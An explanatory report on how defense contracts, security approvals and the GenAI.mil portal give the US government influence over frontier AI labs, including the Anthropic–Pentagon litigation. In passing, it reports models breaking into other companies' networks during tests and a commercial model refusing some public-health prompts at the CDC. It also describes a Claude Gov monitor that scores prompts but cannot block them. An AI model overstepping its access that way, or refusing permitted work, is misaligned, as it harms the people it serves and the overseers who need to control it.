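# Soft nationalization: how defense contracts and government integration give the US state influence over frontier AI companies

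## What is soft nationalization, and how can a state influence a company it does not own?

Soft nationalization is the gradual growth of state control over a private company through contracts, rules and access, without a change of ownership. Writers on AI policy use the term mainly for the ties between the US government and the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The government owns none of them, but it buys their models, decides which models may run on secret networks, tests some of them before release and has commissioned a few technology executives as reserve officers. The main agency involved is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under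 either name.

### A forecast from 2024

Cheng and Katzke (2024), two researchers at the AI governance group Convergence Analysis, gave the first full statement of the idea in *Soft Nationalization*. They were responding to the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had predicted that the US government would gather frontier AI research into one state-run project modeled on the Manhattan Project. They thought this unlikely. The corporations behind several leading labs were worth more than a trillion dollars each, and the chipmaker Nvidia about three trillion. A takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance, and American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI.

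The state would also have little need to take over the labs. Cheng and Katzke reasoned that private US labs lead the field, that advanced AI affects military and cyber power, and that the US government ranks technological superiority near the top of its security goals. Officials will therefore want a say over what the labs build and who gets it. But they will care most about particular matters, such as weapons, cyber defense and keeping the technology from China, and they can influence those without owning the labs.

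The paper lists thirteen sets of "policy levers", most of them graded from mild to severe. Government oversight, for instance, ranges from monitoring to inspections to permanent liaisons inside a lab, similar to the resident inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. Other sets cover a lab's customers, large training runs, security practices and researchers' clearances. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to combine levers as events seemed to require, and to turn to ownership only as a last resort. The government buys a company outright in only one of their three scenarios. That company is a biotech startup in 2035 whose software makes it easy to design viruses that target chosen groups of people.

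Cheng and Katzke were making a forecast. They said they were advocating neither a national-security approach to AI nor any of the levers on their list. They wanted people working on AI safety to plan around a realistic picture of the government.

The term fits mild cases least well. States and companies sign contracts and file reports all the time, and calling one such tie nationalization sounds alarmist, as Cheng and Katzke granted when a reader raised the point. They forecast that many modest ties will together give officials a large say.

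A later essay, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, arranges similar measures in stages. The government first monitors the labs through reporting and testing. It then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and finally involves the labs in classified development and military operations. The essay concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway" in the United States. But the stages have not happened in this order. Defense agencies were using frontier models from 2024, well before the government restricted access to a released one in June 2026.

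### Owning, regulating and buying

Other writers define soft nationalization differently. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses "hard" nationalization to mean outright government ownership and "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships. Tech Policy Press uses a still broader definition that includes equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government procurement, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has begun. Even Cheng and Katzke include minority shareholdings in their list of levers.

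The Trump administration has taken direct equity positions in more than a dozen companies, by the American Action Forum's count. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the administration were in very preliminary talks in July 2026 about a 5 percent government stake. From here on, however, soft nationalization means control without ownership, and even a small government shareholding counts as ownership.

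The line belongs there because a shareholder acts from inside the company, by voting, appointing directors or blocking a decision. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, for example, is a special share that lets it veto certain decisions. The R Street Institute reports that the administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

A regulator acts from outside the company. It needs a law that authorizes it to act, and its rules normally apply to every company of a given kind. A company must follow these rules, though it can challenge them in court.

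A customer has much less control. It can make requests, pay for what it wants or take its business elsewhere, but the supplier can refuse. Either side gains power when the other cannot easily do without it.

In an invented case, a small firm makes brake pads and sells most of them to a railway. In the first year the railway asks for a different compound, and the firm agrees at once because it would have to close without that order. Ten years later the railway has designed its new trains around these pads, its mechanics know no other kind, and its safety certificates name the part. The railway now asks for something the firm dislikes, and the firm refuses. The railway can still cancel, but it would then spend two years testing and certifying a substitute while its trains ran on the pads already in its depots. Each side can now hurt the other, so who gives way depends on how long each could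 hold out and how much each cares about the point in dispute.

The Pentagon has faced some of the same problem as the railway. It broke with Anthropic in February 2026 and was still moving classified work off the company's models in mid-September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Now suppose that the railway also issues the safety certificates for every brake maker in the country. Its position is now closer to that of a government, which can be a company's customer and also hold legal powers over it. A brake maker that refuses the railway may lose not just an order, as it would with a private buyer, but the right to sell to anyone in the trade. Much of the litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about which of the Pentagon's actions were within a customer's rights and which were uses of state power. The U.S. District Court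 for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes but found the wider penalties on Anthropic unlawful. A federal appeals court then upheld a designation that the Pentagon had made under a separate statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

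### Four channels of influence

A state can influence the decisions of a company it does not own through money, permission, information and people. Most of the levers that Cheng and Katzke list use at least one of these.

Money is the most obvious source of influence. A contract brings in revenue, and the hope of a bigger one may matter more to the company than the first. A cancellation can also frighten off other customers. Sometimes a company wants a government deal that brings in almost no revenue. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, announced that they could have ChatGPT for $1 per agency, a deal that GSA (2025) called the first of its kind. OpenAI presumably wanted the users.

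Permission covers things that a company can get only from a government, such as a security clearance, approval to run on a military network or an exemption from a ban. Officials lose little by granting or withholding them.

Agencies learn what a new model can do, and the lab learns what agencies want and what worries them. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which labs can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. Officials can then object early enough to affect the release. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives already think the government expects them to provide this access, even though the order makes it voluntary.

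Finally, the state can influence a company through people, including executives who take reserve commissions, former officials who join company boards, and engineers who work inside agencies. For example, a former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board. This kind of influence is the hardest to trace because it can work through personal ties and a shared outlook, without leaving a written record.

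None of these channels by itself gives the state leverage, which is the ability to change a company's decision by offering or withholding something the company needs. A lab may sell the Pentagon a product it would have built anyway, gaining a customer without making any concession. Showing leverage would require evidence that the company would otherwise have decided differently, which outsiders can seldom see clearly.

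### How the Pentagon buys AI

Most federal purchases must follow detailed rules on competition, pricing and accounting. OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was exempt from most of these rules because it was a prototype agreement made under "other transaction" authority. In a 2017 provision reproduced in the U.S. Code, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to prefer such agreements for science and prototyping programs where appropriate.

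The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the authority puts the limits at $500 million for a prototype project and $100 million for certain follow-on production. To exceed them, Pentagon leaders must determine in writing that the work is essential to critical national security objectives, and must inform Congress.

There are also conditions on who takes part. According to DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, an agreement must meet one of four:

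- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institute plays a significant part. (A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company that has not lately worked under the Pentagon's full cost-accounting rules.)
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds that the circumstances justify the agreement.

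A software company new to defense work will usually satisfy the first.

Because few standard clauses apply, the two sides must negotiate much of the agreement, which can include what the military may do with the product. The Pentagon can also follow a prototype with a production award without holding a new competition. This gives the company that won the prototype award a large advantage and gives the Pentagon a reason to stay with it.

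Press reports of these deals tend to lead with the contract ceiling, the most that the government may spend. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* put the value of OpenAI's June 2025 agreement at a "potential $200 million". The Pentagon's own notice, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, also says that the department obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 at signing, about 1 percent of the ceiling. The Pentagon could spend the rest later or keep it. Both figures matter for a study of influence, because the company had secured only the smaller amount but could hope to receive up to the larger one.

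A model's Impact Level (IL), a rating on the Pentagon's scale for cloud security, determines where it may run. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covers secret data, while IL7 is a semi-official name for still more sensitive networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Claude, Anthropic's main model, gained approval for IL4 and IL5 in June 2025. That approval allows Claude to be used for a great deal of office work, but not on secret networks. Fewer suppliers qualify at each higher level, which will make it harder for the Pentagon to drop one of them.

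A usage policy is a company's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in. At the Pentagon, however, the policy was what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the department used the model. The wording of the contract was therefore the company's main protection. An "any lawful use" clause removes that protection by letting the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, regardless of the usage policy.

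### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

The district court's order sets out most of the events up to March 2026 as undisputed facts, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records the later steps in the appeals court.

- 2024: US intelligence and defense agencies begin using Claude.
- August 2024: Cheng and Katzke publish their forecast.
- March 2025: The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov, a version for national security users.
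- 16 June 2025: OpenAI (2025) launches OpenAI for Government, and the Pentagon announces its prototype agreement with the company.
- July 2025: Google, Anthropic and xAI join OpenAI as Pentagon suppliers, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reports.
- August 2025: The General Services Administration announces government-wide deals for ChatGPT and Claude.
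- Autumn 2025: The Pentagon asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models.
- 9 January 2026: Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; OpenAI announces a new Pentagon agreement, Fortune (2026) reports.
- Early March 2026: The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
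- 9 March 2026: Anthropic sues in two federal courts.
- 8 April 2026: The appeals court in Washington, D.C., declines to suspend the designation.
- June 2026: An executive order creates voluntary pre-release access; the government temporarily restricts access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.
- July 2026: News emerges of talks on a government stake in OpenAI.
- 27 August 2026: The district court in California rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
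- 31 August 2026: ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports.
- 8 September 2026: The Intercept reveals the four labs' contract papers after a records lawsuit, in Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.
- 25 September 2026: The appeals court rejects Anthropic's challenge.
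- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case.
- 20 November 2026: The full court has yet to decide on that request, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

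## What did the Pentagon buy from the labs in 2025?

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon hired four frontier labs, including OpenAI, to build prototypes of military tools on top of their commercial models. Each award had a $200 million ceiling, with about $2 million committed at signing. The Pentagon also bought a good deal of advice from the labs, which few people noticed because the contract texts were not public until September 2026.

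### Four nearly identical agreements

The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to combine its scattered AI projects. The office had its own reasons to want a large contract. Breaking Defense (2025) reported rumors of cuts or a merger, and said key posts were still empty after the change of administration.

CDAO signed a contract with OpenAI in June 2025. On 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same maximum value as OpenAI's. The Pentagon described the task in almost the same words in each contract notice, as building prototypes of frontier AI for national security problems, both in "warfighting" and in the "enterprise" work of running a very large organization.

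CDAO mainly wanted "agentic" software, which can take actions as well as produce text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of an agent that can book vacation hotels with your credit card, where a chatbot can only suggest them. CDAO did not name equivalent military tasks. OpenAI was a little more specific, mentioning analyzing data on acquisition programs and defending networks against cyberattack, according to GovConWire.

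The dates and sums below come from HigherGov's contract database entries for OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*), Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*).

| Lab | Company that signed | Start | End | Ceiling | Committed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | 15 June 2027 (at first 2026) | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
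| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |

All four entries, even Google's, list a nontraditional contractor as a significant participant, because a company's size plays no part in that test.

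### The ceiling and the money

The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon would reach that total only if it exercised every option on all four agreements, as Breaking Defense pointed out. It committed just under $8 million in total at signing.

Only OpenAI's entry gives a later figure. When HigherGov last updated it on 31 March 2026, the end date had moved back a year and the award's value had risen by one dollar. OpenAI had signed documents on 6 and 27 February that expanded the work. The entries for the other three labs date from August 2025, so they don't show whether the Pentagon added money later.

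These figures are a minimum, because agencies do not have to report prototype agreements on USASpending.gov, the government's main public site for tracking its spending. Poulson adds in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the older database where such deals did appear began redirecting visitors in late February 2026 to a new site that requires a government login. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 whether CDAO had placed any orders under the four deals, an official declined to answer directly.

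Other parts of the department can also fund a lab. In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov lists it at $3.5 million, all committed, which is about 75 percent more than CDAO had committed to OpenAI under the $200 million deal. Poulson found almost no coverage of the Cyber Command agreement.

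Accounts of the contract type differ too. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) described the four labs competing for individual orders. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described indefinite-quantity contracts, in which the customer places orders as needed. The Pentagon called each contract a "fixed amount" prototype agreement in its notices. Under all three descriptions, the Pentagon had promised each company about $2 million and did not have to spend more.

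The sum was tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, so $2 million was less than two hours of sales. Even the full $200 million, spread over two years, would have added only about 1 percent a year to its revenue. A threat to withhold either amount would probably not have changed a decision at OpenAI.

The labs presumably wanted something other than the first payment. OpenAI and xAI both used their awards to announce new government businesses. All four labs also had a reason to join the program early, because they might later win a production contract without competing for it.

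### What the labs and the Pentagon tell each other

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the contract documents, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and obtained more than 400 pages, which LASST has posted on its website. They include the original agreements and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that one document, which contains disputed wording about how rarely a model should refuse requests, was a draft the government released by mistake. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) notes that the lawsuit sought only final versions and that none of the documents is marked as a draft.

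All four agreements contain a provision on "information sharing", and Biddle shows that the sharing was meant to go both ways. The Pentagon may give the labs briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets for its own uses. A benchmark dataset is a set of test problems for comparing models. If the problems came from real military tasks, a lab would learn fairly exactly what the department wants a model to be good at.

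The labs agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models and to brief it on how those models perform, on current and likely future uses, and on where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to report on how US adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on deploying it responsibly. Some briefings would take place in classified settings.

This gives the Pentagon foresight that an ordinary customer would not have. The passages Biddle quotes provide for forecasts of upcoming models, but they don't include any right to hold a model back.

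The labs gain influence too. They agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, so the department takes advice on how to adopt a product from the companies that sell it. Officials can compare advice from four labs, each of which has an interest in pointing out the others' weaknesses. But all four would profit if the Pentagon used more AI sooner, so comparing their advice would not help much in deciding how much AI to use or how soon.

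Engineers and policy staff from the labs were also to join officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined situation to see where their plans fail. They might, for example, imagine that an AI system has passed on a false report to a commander as fact, and discuss who would catch the error. The Pentagon hoped all these exchanges would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It therefore expected to influence how the models developed as well as to use them. It is not clear whether any of the refinements would be included in the versions that the labs sell to everyone else.

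Finally, the labs agreed in the contracts to predict the risks of their own technology through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". According to the contracts, the labs know best what the next models will be able to do, and the Pentagon can use their forecasts "to avoid strategic surprise". If a model due in six months will be much better at finding flaws in software, for example, the people who defend military networks would want to know beforehand.

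### Engineers in military headquarters

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which extended its work to classified networks, brought the company even closer to military operations. OpenAI would embed engineers with the military to help government employees install and use the system. The company "can" send them to combatant commands, which direct operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyberwarfare, and to the parts of the armed services that work under those commands. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* calls them "forward-deployed" engineers and says they will hold security clearances.

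The clause permits these postings, but it is not evidence that any engineer has yet gone to a command. Companies that sell complicated software often station engineers with a large customer because the customer's staff cannot make the product work alone. This also makes the customer depend on the supplier. After engineers spend a year adapting a system to one headquarters' maps, message formats and habits, they may be harder to replace than the model.

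Such postings might also give a lab a view it otherwise lacks of how the military uses its product. Biddle recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. An engineer working in the headquarters might know, but would not be allowed to share classified information with colleagues who lack a clearance, so the company's leaders could remain almost as ignorant as before.

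### What the government blacked out

As the work grew, the Pentagon added items to those it had bought in July 2025. The government redacted the descriptions of the new items in the documents it released, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality.

The government blacked out two particularly important parts of OpenAI's February amendment. One is the entire "System Oversight" section, which might explain whether the company can monitor or restrict how the military uses its models. The other is the text about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". None of the released Google or xAI documents has an oversight section, but that is weak evidence of a difference between the labs, since The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks in September 2026.

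In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies in May without giving lawmakers substantive details. She asked for the full text of each contract and any changes either side had proposed during negotiations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, likewise finds that military AI has faced "minimal transparency", which shields it from oversight by lawmakers and the public.

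### Who owns what they build?

Biddle's account of the papers includes no clause on who owns the results. Ownership, like most terms of a prototype agreement, depends on what each lab negotiated. But the Pentagon's general policy gives a good idea of what it wants, and one lab has said publicly what it will not hand over.

The Pentagon published a guide in August 2025 on acquiring intellectual property in AI systems. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an analysis for business lawyers, explains that the department wants licenses to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system throughout its life, in some cases without the original developer's help. The right to upgrade is difficult to secure because the Pentagon usually asks for the data it needs to operate and maintain equipment, which does not normally include the right to improve it.

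The concern behind the policy dates back to at least 2006, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data on several weapon systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. Without those rights, they could not freely change their maintenance plans to save money. The Pentagon calls it "vendor lock" when only the manufacturer can do such work. The problem could come up sooner with AI, since a model may need replacing within months, while an aircraft can stay in service for decades.

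The guide came out a month after the July awards, so it could not have shaped their original terms, but officials could have applied it to the later amendments.

A lab's most valuable property is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run and modify the model without its maker. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the companies had shared their weights. An Anthropic official said the company does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions.

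At least from Anthropic, then, the Pentagon bought the use of a model, not the model itself. Ownership is more complicated when a lab adapts a model using government data. Suppose the Navy gives a lab ten years of ship-repair reports, and the lab trains a version of its model on them. The Navy would still own the reports, but the adapted model would consist of the lab's weights, slightly changed, and the Navy couldn't run it without the lab's consent. If they had a dispute, the Navy could take the reports to a competitor, but it would have to pay for the adaptation again and test the new model from the beginning.

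The lab would still have a model containing traces of the reports. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, warned in 2025 that outsiders can sometimes recover sensitive training data by studying a model's answers. A contract would therefore need to specify whether the lab must delete the adapted model and whether it may use what it learned for other customers. OpenAI's "Mission Models" may raise these questions, but the relevant text is blacked out.

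### Critics and defenders of the arrangement

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in military conflict, thinks the papers undermine the labs' public promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken of firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Goodfriend told Biddle that months earlier they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. She describes their engineers as working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing.

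The papers clearly support her on how closely the two sides agreed to work, but they are less conclusive about weapons. The contract lists "autonomous systems" as one area in which the parties hoped to refine the models. That term can cover weapons that pick their own targets, but also supply drones or programs that patch software. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The blacked-out passages might settle the matter, but only the government and the companies can read them.

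Khlaaf objects mainly to the risk forecasts. She told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that the labs' forecasts have so far offered little evidence. In her view, the forecasts focus too much on an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence, topics that suit the companies. She also doubted that the labs were fit to advise on safeguards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She would rather rely on independent assessors.

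Her point about incentives seems right, but it doesn't mean the Pentagon should do without the forecasts, since a lab knows things about its next model that an outside assessor can't find out until later. The danger is that officials will accept the forecasts without checking them, and Khlaaf's earlier criticism, from 2025, is stronger on that point. She told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had taken over the four awards, and that the department had recently cut its operational testing office in half. She also said that xAI's model Grok, which had just praised Hitler after the company changed its instructions, showed how much control a supplier keeps over a system the military might rely on.

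A defense official told the outlet that the department would use the prototypes to assess the models' opportunities and risks, and would manage risk throughout. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental projects may not need full testing beforehand, but she thought these called for a higher standard because the department had announced them for "critical national security challenges". Shanahan supported experimenting with the models but thought the official had missed an easy chance to explain how the testing would work. He said that before operational use, the Pentagon should have the companies' own test results and be able to run tests itself.

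The Pentagon works closely with the labs because they have the technology and the people who understand it. In its announcement, CDAO stressed that these companies build the most advanced models and lead research into the models' benefits and risks. Reformers in Congress had been urging the department for years to buy more from commercial industry, especially in information technology, where they expected better products at lower prices. OpenAI says that its tools support legitimate national security work, including cyber defense, and that it will keep working with the department to make sure the military deploys them safely.

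A lab can also be of considerable use to the Pentagon without an "all-in" relationship, Trope concludes. After thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, the company did not seek to renew its contract. Trope recounts that over the next three years Google won other military work, such as spotting corrosion on Navy ships and helping the Air Force maintain its aircraft.

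The agreements were also meant to give the Pentagon a choice of suppliers. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". He therefore wanted several models available at once, and called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's, as Vincent reports. By the break with Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon had held matching agreements with all four labs for seven months, but these had not given its users four working models on secret networks.

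## How did the models enter classified and civilian government systems?

Anthropic's models reached the Pentagon's secret networks more than a year before its rivals' models did, through two companies that already worked there. Most of the department's staff first got official access to a frontier model through GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's and xAI's models reached both the secret networks and GenAI.mil during 2026.

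### Claude on the secret networks

Secret networks have no connection to the public internet, so intelligence analysts can't use a model on them through a lab's website. The model has to run on servers inside the network, and the government must approve those servers and the software around them. Anthropic met these requirements in 2024 through a deal with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies. The two partners operated the cloud service and the secure platform on which Claude ran (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*).

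OpenAI took longer, and says it stayed out of classified work at first because it did not think its safeguards were ready. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems in February 2026.

Many people used Claude through other companies' products. Palantir built it into Maven, the successor to the drone-footage project Google had left, and other contractors built it into their own tools. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, again through partners' platforms.

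Claude Gov had looser rules than the commercial product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the Pentagon's usage policy permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. An agency might want a special version because the commercial model can refuse some of its prompts. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for public health work.

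### What a lab can see and change after delivery

The lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly revealed, in unusual detail, how a lab's model is tested and approved after delivery. Anthropic gives the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the model's security and behavior, partly by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the tests. If the Pentagon is satisfied, it approves that particular model for use.

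From then on, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read what users type. The model doesn't change with use. Software companies can usually patch their products, but Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the department tests before approving.

Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic has no access to the scores. If an officer asked Claude Gov for help with something the contract forbids, the model might refuse because of its training. Anthropic would learn of the request only from the department, a contractor or the press.

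The district court took these facts from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government had reason to contest but did not rebut. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. It later backed away from that argument and said it was worried that the company could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it.

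The later worry at least concerns a stage at which the lab has real influence. Once Claude is on a secret network, Anthropic can affect its use only through the training it has already done, the contract it has already signed, and its ability to decline to supply the next model. Declining would soon hurt the Pentagon because models become outdated quickly.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement for its classified work, in which its models will run only in the cloud with all of the company's technical safeguards, and safety researchers will stay involved alongside its embedded engineers, according to the contracting news site Executive Gov. The company also refuses to install its models on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as drones) because doing so might enable autonomous weapons.

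If this works as OpenAI describes, the company will know more about how the military uses its models than Anthropic knew about the military's use of its own. How much more depends on what OpenAI's staff are allowed to see, which the redacted oversight section of the contract may specify.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon built GenAI.mil for its whole workforce of about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on the portal, which is approved at IL5 and so cannot be used for secret data. Hegseth told staff he expected every member of the department to "login, learn it" and use it in their work immediately. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force all adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred general AI system.

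Officials had planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon after GenAI.mil's launch. Claude was not added, because talks about putting it on the portal turned into the dispute over "any lawful use" terms. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's arrival on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June the company expected a debut in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August, more than six months after OpenAI's announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing.

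The Pentagon's version, ChatGPT Mil, is for unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. Vincent reports that staff can upload files and save instructions for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms.

Use of the portal grew quickly, though officials and reporters have counted its users in different ways:

- Early 2025: About 80,000 people in the department use generative AI of any kind, much of it built in-house, according to an official quoted by Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*.
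- 1 May 2026: More than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, according to a Pentagon press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.
- 15 June 2026: The portal has 1.5 million "daily" users, writes Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.
- 2 July 2026: The total is almost 1.7 million, in Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.
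- 22 September 2026: James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, says that 1.7 million people have used the portal and that about 500,000 seem to use AI almost every day.
- 24 September 2026: More than 2 million people used it in a single week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports.

The last two figures cannot both be current, since a portal's weekly users can't outnumber its total users. Mazol's total matches the one from early July, so it was probably out of date. The "daily" label from June also looks wrong, because Mazol counted only half a million near-daily users three months later.

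The half million matter most for judging how far the Pentagon depends on these models, because someone who logged in once on Hegseth's instructions would hardly notice if the portal closed. Some managers are trying to turn occasional users into regular ones. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the office without running it through AI at least once. Pentagon officials have also boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

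But another official said Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the way the department had set up the portal. GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox, gave other software no way to use its models, and did not let this official build agents. The Pentagon, however, says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. It may be counting simple assistants with saved instructions, which would do much less than the word "agent" suggests.

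### Eight companies for the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The first list named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. Oracle joined a few hours later. Of these eight companies, only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were connected to the four prototype agreements of 2025.

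Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department wanted a mix of infrastructure companies, proprietary models and open-source models. Open-source models could considerably weaken a supplier's leverage over the department, because if a company publishes its model's weights, the Pentagon can keep running the model even after a dispute with the company.

The announcement left unclear which of the eight companies' systems were ready to use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details, and that the Pentagon gave no start dates or payment amounts. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies had full authorization. By September, ChatGPT and Grok were running in Maven, but Mazol still described spreading frontier models across the secret and top secret networks,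 and into the most restricted programs, as future work.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, called the agreements "long overdue". She said much of the department's work is forms, briefing papers and talking points, which these models could greatly help with. She also thought that people who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the systems differ and make mistakes. In her view, the Pentagon must train its staff to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, before that helps on a large scale.

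### Civilian agencies and the national laboratories

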